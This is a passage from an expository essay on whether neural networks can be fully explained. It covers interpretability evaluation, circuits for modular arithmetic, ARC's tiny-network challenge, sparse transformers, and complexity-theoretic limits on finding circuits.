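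The J-space is only a small part of the model, and most of the model's features lie outside it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed it, Claude could still write fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it did much worse at complex reasoning. The lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and its basic version covers only concepts that a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary can express. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete.

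The lens shows which words the model is disposed to produce, not what people are able to describe. So activity that can't be translated into words with the lens isn't necessarily beyond human understanding, though someone who believes in cognitive closure might look for it there. Native speakers often can't state the rules of their grammar, but linguists have worked out many of them. Researchers may need to try other tools on the activity outside the J-space before concluding that they need new concepts.

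Outsiders can check some of these results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of models with public weights, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens. Reproducing a method on a small model does not confirm what Anthropic found in its own larger models, whose weights are private.

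### The missing standard

Researchers still disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. In one common measure, a language model labels a feature from examples, then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Accurate predictions count as a sign that the feature is interpretable.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a test of such scores. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models. The labels may have described real patterns in the text, such as the presence of a particular word, which remain detectable even after processing by random weights. But a high average score could not show that the features reflected anything the model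 had learned.

Interventions such as swapping Texas for California are stronger evidence because they change what the model does. They too can mislead, either because of self-repair or because researchers try several strengths and layers and report the clearest effect. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect, and they call the resulting confirmation very coarse.

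Barez and colleagues, whose review covers methods up to mid-2026, find that researchers often judge explanations by whether they seem intuitively right. They say the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested, and they count better evaluation and tests of safety benefits among the field's most pressing open problems. Panelists at the 2016 workshop could not agree on what "interpretable" meant, and ten years later researchers still use "feature" and even "mechanistic interpretability" in different senses.

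Of the obstacles in large models, this one most clearly reflects a missing concept. The difficulty is about what an explanation should achieve and has little to do with the number of parameters. Researchers can already apply some remedies. They can run every method on an untrained model as well, compare it with a simple probe, and state in advance what an intervention should do. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions of evaluation, so that people no longer mistake a claim to have changed a behaviour for a claim to have found its mechanism.

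## Why do networks of a few hundred parameters still resist full explanation?

If large models are opaque only because they are large, people should be able to explain small ones completely. Explanations of small networks are also easier to judge, because researchers can often check them against every possible input. The best-known successful explanation is of a network that learned to add.

### Addition on a circle

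In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that adds modulo 113. Sums wrap around like hours on a clock, returning to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a transformer, the type behind modern language models, with one attention layer and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those answers, but grokking, the sudden improvement on new examples, came only after about 10,000 rounds of training.

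The network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The researchers worked out that the network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

A smaller case shows how this works. With five numbers, each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 lies at 216° and 4 at 288°. The network represents a position by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

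cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

The results, −0.81 and 0.59, are the coordinates of the point at 144°, two steps around the circle. This point represents 2, which is 3 + 4 modulo 5. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its point and this one. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

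With 113 numbers on a single circle, the points are so close together that the best wrong answer scores 0.998, while the right one scores 1. The network avoids mistakes by using five circles, each of which arranges the numbers in a different order. On one of them, each number is 14/113 of a turn from the next, so an answer that is wrong by 8 lands almost on top of the right one. But if all five circles count equally, that wrong answer totals only 1.4, while the right one totals 5.

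Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, performance fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved it. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula involving one frequency, and that replacing them with their formulas did not affect accuracy. The account also explained the grokking. The circuit for adding formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement, which came when training removed the memorised answers.

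Nobody designed this unusual method, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it. So people can sometimes understand an algorithm that training produced.

### How complete was the account?

Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Within two years, other researchers had found a gap in the explanation, as well as similar networks it did not fit.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. A network whose attention layer always gave both numbers equal weight used another method, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. In the example with five numbers, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction of 252°, halfway between their angles. The numbers 0 and 2 have the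 same sum, 2, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 72°. Doubling either angle and ignoring full turns gives 144°, the position of 2.

The Pizza method works poorly when two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The network got 32.8% of the sums right using one of its circles and 91.4% using three. Some other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method side by side, and others used more complex methods without circles.

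An explanation of one network can therefore be wrong about another that differs only slightly. But this may depend on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. If the argument is right, the two explanations differ in their details, but a more general explanation applies to both kinds of network.

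The gap concerned the neurons themselves. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that earlier work had described what enters and leaves the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. They solved this for Pizza networks. Each neuron cuts off a cosine wave below zero, and each has its own shift, φ. Added together, the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. Over a full turn, that area is

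∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here k sets the frequency and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, as the task requires. Yip and colleagues used this explanation to bound the layer's error without trying every input. They also found the same pattern in 150 other networks.

Multiplication seemed much harder to interpret than addition, because earlier studies had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used all the frequencies at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this apparent mess came from analysing the network with waves suited to addition. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so every number except 0 can be written as a power of 2. To multiply 3 by 4, which are 2³ and 2², one can add the exponents to get 5. Since the powers repeat every four steps, 2⁵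 is the same as 2¹, so the answer is 2, which matches 12 modulo 5. The network multiplies in this way, by adding exponents on a circle, and it again showed a few clean frequencies when the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent.

This is a small, real example of a missing concept. The network looked unintelligible until someone applied the right piece of existing mathematics.

### The second-largest number

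In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each was trained on a simple task. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that ARC has seriously tried to understand has 432 parameters, and ARC has not succeeded.

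ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 7, 5, the answer is the third position. These networks read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. At the end, they score every position, and the position with the highest score is their answer.

The smallest such network has two neurons and ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that always gets the answer right. After reading the first number, x₀, its two neurons hold

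h₁ = max(0, x₀) and h₂ = max(0, −x₀).

After the second number, x₁, they hold

p = max(0, x₁ − h₁ + h₂) and q = max(0, −x₁ + h₁ − h₂).

The first position's score is p − q, and the second's is q − p. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second, p is 2 and q is 0, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network correctly picks the first position. Since h₁ − h₂ always equals x₀, the whole network just subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign.

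The trained network does this with less tidy weights, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC could explain these mistakes too. The possible pairs of numbers fall into six regions, and in each one the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. In the two regions that contain the pairs with equal or very close numbers, a₀ and a₁ have to match almost exactly, and they do so to within about one part in 2,048. From the remaining mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate very close to the measured one.

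### A strict test of understanding

ARC counts this calculation as an explanation because it starts from the weights. What ARC calls a mechanistic estimate deduces how well a network performs from its structure, without running it on examples and counting the correct answers. One test of such an estimate is whether it is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimate for the ten-weight network easily passes this test, because sampling would need tens of thousands of examples to measure such a rare error.

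ARC's stricter test is surprise accounting, which adds how surprising the explanation is to how surprising the behaviour remains once someone has the explanation, both measured in bits. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads, or 256 bits. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. That observation adds 1 bit for the explanation but reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true. Establishing this takes 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates and leaves nothing surprising, so the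 total is 23 bits.

An explanation is complete if its total in bits is no larger than the amount of selection that training used to arrive at the network. For the ten-weight network, ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions, and 22 for the two close matches. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly equals the amount of selection training needed.

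This analysis involved checking the regions one by one, which is possible only for very small networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

### Where the explanation stops

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features instead. It found that one neuron holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum, so after 3, 7, 5, 9 the two hold 7 and 2. Other neurons use the maximum with one particular recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that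 number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, although it needs 22 neurons. So people can design and explain a network that does the task better than the trained one, but still can't explain how the trained one works. ARC has described five of the trained network's 16 neurons, and most of the other eleven have too many connections for the same approach. The five descriptions are approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors add up.

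Readers who took up the challenge have made some progress on the same network. One described four neurons as weighted combinations of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those neurons, though nearer 95% in some cases. The reader admitted that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. It left most of the network untouched and only partly explained how the network's weights produce the pattern. Another analysis found that the network's state follows a spiral as it processes the input, with the angle recording a number's position. A commenter replied that this seemed to be getting close, but asked for an estimate of accuracy derived from the weights. Nobody in the discussion accepted either account as complete.

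One could object that ARC's standard is too strict. A cardiologist can understand the heart without being able to calculate from its cells how often it will miss a beat. By a looser standard, the 432-parameter network is already partly understood, and the network that adds modulo 113 is understood quite well. But by that looser standard, people called the modulo 113 network fully explained when no one had yet explained how its neurons worked.

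The dimensions Nanda and colleagues give imply that their network has about 227,000 parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the one ARC has been unable to explain fully. The larger network is easier to describe because almost all of its computation uses five frequencies, whereas the smaller one seems to mix several partial methods.

ARC has since had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of networks with random weights. The test networks had about 330,000 weights, and the method beat random sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that a random network has no structure that anyone needs to point out. The method starts by treating the activity as if it followed a bell curve, then corrects for small departures. Training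 can make more complicated departures important, and ARC does not yet have a way to find the ones that matter. The difficulty with the 432 parameters therefore comes almost entirely from what training did to them rather than from their number.

This 432-weight network is a good candidate for a counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis that no small network is inference-opaque. Experts have inspected the weights at length and still can't give a general account of why the network produces its outputs. Søgaard could reply that the network is effectively larger than 432 weights, since it uses the same weights ten times in a row.

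### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one with every other part of the model frozen at its average activity.

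One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two neurons near the start of the model. One detects quotation marks of either kind, while the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the position where the closing mark belongs. The full circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections and performs the task almost perfectly.

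Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a failure that nobody had seen.

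These circuits are much smaller than earlier ones. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task is to complete a sentence such as "Emma and Jack were at the station, and Jack gave a ticket to" with "Emma". In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao points out that this circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. The researchers did not try to explain the ordinary neurons. Gao says his team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

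Gao acknowledges that the comparison is difficult because his team trained new models, whereas the older work explained an existing one. In a fairer comparison, between sparse and ordinary models that predict code equally well, his team found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading ones, and they haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work.

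The sparse models may also be readable outside the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But Gao says randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in his team's circuits.

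At least for simple abilities, then, much of the opacity comes from how ordinary training packs a computation into the weights, and the ability itself can be easy to understand. Gao and colleagues have begun to connect sparse models to ordinary ones. In an early test, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated that change into the activity of an ordinary model, and made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other type.

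### When weights look random

Some networks seem to have no structure. *Is the end of Insight in Sight?* describes a network whose weights looked random after it was trained on a physics problem. One might conclude that the network's solution has no explanation.

Weights that look random may still be organized. If someone shuffled all the weights of a working network, a chart of how many weights have each value would not change, but the network would almost certainly stop working. The information that makes it work is therefore in the arrangement of the weights, which the chart leaves out. The network that multiplies modulo 113 also looked disorderly until researchers put the numbers in the right order. If a network's weights really were random, ARC's results suggest that its average behaviour would be easier to estimate than that of a trained network.

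When a network's weights look random, examining them in one way has revealed no pattern. This would be evidence of a limit on what any explainer could understand only if many different methods had also failed.

### Weighing the four hypotheses

The network's 432 parameters fit on one page, so a simple capacity limit can't explain why researchers have failed to explain it fully, but a subtler capacity limit might. Each neuron is either on or off after each number, which makes 160 on-off settings for one list of ten. A person could follow any one combination of these settings, but not all the combinations that can occur. A computer could list many more, but under surprise accounting, a list longer than the weights would not count as an explanation. Researchers therefore need an idea that covers many combinations at once, as the five frequencies do for addition.

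These results don't suggest that humans are cognitively closed to that idea. People understand the task, have built better networks for it by hand, and keep explaining more of the trained one. But the results are little evidence about whether humans are cognitively closed to ideas in large models, since translation or legal reasoning might require concepts that aren't needed to find the second-largest number.

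A limit that applies to any explainer is harder to rule out. The trained network is wrong on about one list in twenty, and some of its weights may reflect accidents of training that have no shorter description. Under surprise accounting, ARC accepts a table of memorised facts as a good enough explanation when no shorter one exists. But finding the best explanation could still be impossible in practice, even if that explanation is short.

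The history of research on networks that do modular arithmetic best fits the view that the science is immature. Researchers found the main idea first, then the exceptions, then the missing steps, and they could explain multiplication once they had the right mathematics. ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. If a few people fail to fully explain one small network in a limited time, that is weak evidence of a limit to human understanding.

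ARC's executive director argues in *Returning to ARC* that trained networks differ from other computations only in complexity, and thinks it very likely that all of them have good explanations in principle. But ARC's plan also requires that finding an explanation be not much harder than finding the network, so that an automatic search could produce both, and the director puts the chance of that at less than 50%. The 432-parameter network is a discouraging example so far, because training found its weights automatically and researchers who have studied them at length still cannot explain them.

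## Does mathematics rule out a full explanation?

Whether a network has a good explanation is a separate question from whether anyone could find it. Computer scientists have proved theorems relevant to both questions, about how short an explanation can be and how hard it is to find one. A further problem, found in experiments on tiny networks, is that many incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

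### How short can an explanation be?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object or function is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. The shortest program that reproduces a record of a million fair coin tosses is almost certainly about a million bits long, roughly the length of the record itself.

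The choice of programming language has little effect on a function's complexity. A program written in one language will run in another if a translator is included, and the translator's length is the same for every program. The complexity of a function therefore differs between two languages by at most a fixed number of bits.

Most functions have no short program, and a simple count proves it. Take the functions that turn eight true-or-false inputs into a single true or false. The inputs have 256 possible combinations, so there are 2²⁵⁶ such functions. The number of programs of at most k bits is

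1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.

There are fewer than 2²⁴⁶ programs of up to 245 bits, and each computes at most one function. Fewer than one function in a thousand therefore has a program that short, however skilled the programmer. But a trained network isn't a random pick from all possible functions, so this count doesn't give the complexity of any particular network.

Rao (2025) applied this measure to explanations in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and can be interpreted by people. According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, if g is less complex than f by more than a fixed constant, f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

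The proof is short. Suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. That means f could not be more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption that g was simpler.

So the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. It makes precise Søgaard's expectation that a shorter account of a large network must leave more out, but the error it guarantees could be as small as a mistake about one input in a trillion.

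The theorem also concerns the complexity of the function, which can be low even when the network has many weights. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has about 227,000 parameters. If such a network gets every sum right, a one-line program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113 matches all its answers. That program is thousands of times shorter than the list of weights. A program that reproduced the exact score the network gives to every possible answer would have to be longer. The one-line program can be a perfect explanation in Rao's sense without describing the circles and angles the network uses to add.

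Rao also considers functions whose output can't change faster than some set rate. One can approximate such a function by dividing the range of each input into steps and storing one value for every cell of the resulting grid. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 cells and twenty inputs need 10²⁰. This gives an upper limit on the length an explanation needs. Rao also gives a lower limit, but as he states it, the limit can't hold for every function of this kind, because a tiny program can exactly reproduce a function that always returns zero. Some functions with many inputs do need extremely long descriptions, but someone would still have to show that a given network computes one of them.

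### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, took into account the difficulty of the task as well as the model. They proved that four conditions can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the AI does it well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. Instead of defining "interpret", they assumed only that people can't interpret an extremely long explanation, so they needed only to prove that no short, completely faithful explanation exists.

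Their inequality is easiest to understand by building a program. Suppose someone has a completely faithful explanation of how a model responds to a question x. In their sense, this means that a computer could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible answer as precisely as anyone likes. A standard coding method then gives short codes to probable answers and long codes to improbable ones. An answer with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and an answer y to which the model gives probability Q takes about −log₂ Q bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so:

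length of explanation − log₂ Q ≥ C(y | x).

Here C(y | x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the answer given the question. (The full inequality also contains a constant and a small term that grows with the logarithm of the explanation's length.) When the task is complex and the model is good, the right-hand side is large and −log₂ Q is small, because the model gives correct answers a high probability. The explanation must then be long.

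Suppose the right answer contains 1,000 bits that nobody could work out from the question, and the model gives that exact answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The explanation then needs roughly 900 bits, or about 110 characters of text, which is hardly beyond human reach. For a single answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer itself, because a program can always print the answer.

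The inequality requires a longer explanation when one input contains many questions. Suppose the input is a request for the dates of birth of a million people, spread evenly over ninety years. Each date is one of about 33,000 possibilities, so specifying it takes about 15 bits. If the model answers with near certainty, a completely faithful explanation needs about 15 million bits, or more than 600 pages of 3 kilobytes each.

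Those pages would contain dates of birth, which nobody could memorise but anyone could look up. Suzuki and Wang hold that an excessively long explanation is uninterpretable whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long text can be easy to grasp if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, and that their inequality rules out a short equivalent. But a list of birthdays is irregular and still easy to use. In this case the inequality requires a long reference book. Whether someone who can consult that book understands the model depends on what else is in it.

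The result also covers explanations of a model's internal steps, because the same proof applies if the internal values count as part of the output. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they considered only completely faithful explanations and ignored computation time. No one can calculate the complexity of a real task such as conversation, but Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it is high, since text generation worked poorly before large models. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness, explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing rules for AI on that basis.

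### What is in two terabytes?

A trillion parameters of 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. A person reading a 3-kilobyte page every minute, without sleep, would need over 1,200 years to finish them. Much smaller models are also too long to read. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading English nonfiction at average speed, day and night, would take in about 4 billion bits a year, while a model with only a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

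The length theorems, however, concern the shortest program, which may be much shorter than the list of weights. Running the same training program on the same examples, with the same starting values and identical arithmetic, produces the same weights. Their complexity therefore cannot exceed the combined length of the training program, the examples and the starting values. For the network that adds modulo 113, a short program can generate all the sums and starting values, so a few kilobytes are enough to reproduce weights that would fill about 900 kilobytes at 32 bits each.

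This recipe is short and exactly right, but a reader learns nothing from it about circles or angles. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run or whether anyone can follow it. A description can therefore be short and still as opaque as the weights, or long and easy to understand.

For a large language model, how the bits divide between stored facts and mechanism matters more. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas and uses a mechanism to get from Dallas to Austin. No mind could compress ten billion unrelated facts much, but no single fact would be hard to understand, so any deep difficulty would have to come from the mechanism.

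Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the ten billion facts takes 50 bits and that the model also has a million mechanisms that take 1,000 bits each to describe. The facts would fill 62.5 gigabytes and take about forty years of nonstop reading at a page a minute. The mechanisms would fill only 125 megabytes, and a person could read about them in three months of eight-hour days. If each mechanism took a hundred times as many bits, the reading would take more than twenty years, and one person would have little hope of remembering them all.

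The theorems count bits regardless of what the bits do, so how a real model's bits divide between mechanisms and lists is an empirical question. The division may not be sharp, since a rule that forms the past tense of "sing", "ring" and a dozen other verbs is partly a mechanism and partly a list. Google DeepMind's team suspects that much of a model consists of such messy rules of thumb. If so, more of the bits belong to parts that someone would have to explain one by one.

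### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if a short explanation exists, someone has to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied the search for circuits in networks made of plain layers of neurons. The task was to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network, either for one chosen input or for every possible input.

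They proved that both problems are NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of problems, including many in scheduling and routing, for which nobody has found a fast method. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

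One of the proofs turns a puzzle about acquaintances into a network. Suppose five guests come to a party, seven pairs of them know each other, and we want to find out whether any three guests all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with a neuron for each guest, a neuron for each acquainted pair, and two more, which makes 14 neurons in four layers. They set the weights so that a circuit of eight neurons can do the network's job if and only if three such guests exist. Those eight are the neurons for the three guests, the neurons for the three pairs they form, and the two extra neurons. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore solve the puzzle quickly for a party of any size, and computer scientists already knew that the puzzle is NP-hard.

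Trying every possibility is infeasible even for modest networks. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten neurons. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need more than eight million years to test them all.

Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several ways around the problem. Looking only for small circuits doesn't help enough, because under a second widely held conjecture the computing time still becomes unmanageable as the network grows. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't help either, because they proved that no fast method can guarantee to come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage of it one chooses, however small. Their proofs don't rule out a fast method that guarantees, for example, a circuit no more than twice the smallest size.

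Adolfi and colleagues challenged the hope that networks would be easier to understand because scientists can inspect and change every part. Jonas and Kording had already shown with a chip that full access can help very little when the methods are wrong. Adolfi and colleagues add that even the right methods could be too slow. They call their work preliminary and say that practical methods will need extra knowledge about the structure of the problem.

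### Questions no program can answer in general

Some problems remain unsolvable even with unlimited time. By Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "yes". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" if and only if P stops. The checker would then reveal whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

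Gurushankar and Grover connected the theorem to their definition of reverse engineering, which requires finding the smallest changes that give a system a chosen new behaviour. They concluded that, under certain assumptions about the system, no program can do this for every system and every goal. They obtained similar results for other plausible definitions. But they solved the problem for some simple systems, including a network that calculates a Fourier transform (a way of splitting a signal into waves) and a toy version of the brain's reward circuit.

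Rice's theorem depends on computations that might never end. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and if its input has a maximum length, it has only finitely many inputs. Someone could in principle run them all and settle any question about its outputs. But there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ ways to fill an input of 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the test is impossible because of the computation it would take, not because of Rice's theorem. A model working as an agent that can write and reread notes without limit is closer to the systems the theorem covers.

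Ordinary software is subject to Rice's theorem too. No general method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a certain kind of bug. But programmers still understand the programs they write, and they can sometimes prove that a particular program doesn't have that kind of bug.

### Hard for some networks or for all?

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Any fast method must fail on some networks, but those may be nothing like the ones people train. The networks in Adolfi and colleagues' proof come from puzzles. A trained network could be much easier to explain, because gradient descent had to find its weights.

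Adolfi and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Assuming further conjectures, they ruled out fast methods that give the right answer for all but a small number of networks. But the networks people will ever train are a tiny part of all possible networks, so a method could fail on many of the others without anyone noticing. The researchers also point out that there are proofs that training networks to perform complex human-level tasks is intractable. Engineers still train networks, without any guarantee of finding the best weights.

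Decision trees show even more clearly that computational hardness is not the same as opacity. Suppose a bank's decision tree refuses someone a loan. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the applicant, such as a low income and two missed payments, that would lead to a refusal whatever the other facts were. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) recounts a proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees. Yet Søgaard uses a small decision tree as his example of a model that everyone finds transparent. A reader can follow the tree's rules from top to bottom without solving the NP-hard problem.

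The difficulty also depends on exactly what someone wants to know. Bassan and colleagues looked for sets of input features that determine a model's output with a chosen probability, and required that no feature could be dropped. Finding such a set for a single decision remains NP-hard. But they proved that a fast method exists, even for neural networks, when the goal is to explain the model's decisions on average over a fixed collection of data. Adding a feature can lower the probability for a single decision but never lowers the average, so the method can safely remove features one at a time. This result concerns a network's inputs, not its circuits, so it doesn't overturn the proofs about circuits.

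Researchers usually check a circuit by running it on a sample of inputs, but a tiny change to one of those inputs may be enough to make the circuit and the network disagree. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead linked each network to a copy of the circuit so that both received the same input. They used a verification program to prove that the two outputs stayed within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around the chosen images. Their procedure starts with the whole network and tries removing each part in turn, keeping a removal only if the proof still succeeds.

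They compared this with the same procedure using sampled inputs on four standard vision tasks. The parts were single neurons for the handwritten-digit task and image filters for the others.

| Task | Average time: sampling / proof | Average parts in circuit: sampling / proof | Circuits that hold throughout the region: sampling / proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s / 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% / 100% |
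| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s / 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% / 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s / 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% / 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s / 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% / 100% |

The proofs took minutes or most of an hour instead of a fraction of a second, but the circuits were only slightly larger. Most of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the region, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the usual tests.

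Removing parts one at a time doesn't always lead to a small circuit. Suppose three parts of a circuit compute b, a and a, and the two copies of a cancel out in the output. Removing any single part makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of a leaves b, which is the correct output. Hadad and colleagues worked out conditions under which adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Under those conditions, removing parts one at a time can't get stuck in this way, and the resulting circuit contains no group of parts that could still be removed while keeping it faithful.

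Even then, a different circuit might be smaller. To check, the researchers looked for small groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one part. They then calculated the smallest set containing at least one part from each group. No faithful circuit can be smaller than that set. This calculation is also NP-hard, but modern software can often do it in practice. In some runs, the circuit they had already found was the same size as the set, which proved that no faithful circuit was smaller. For those particular networks, they had solved the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest faithful circuit.

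Verification programs can't yet handle the most advanced models, so the method works only on small networks. Each guarantee also covers only a small region around a few images. A circuit identifies which parts matter but not what they do, so somebody still has to interpret it.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether researchers who find a circuit and a convincing interpretation of it can assume they have found the only explanation. They used networks small enough to try every candidate explanation.

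One of their networks computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR perfectly.

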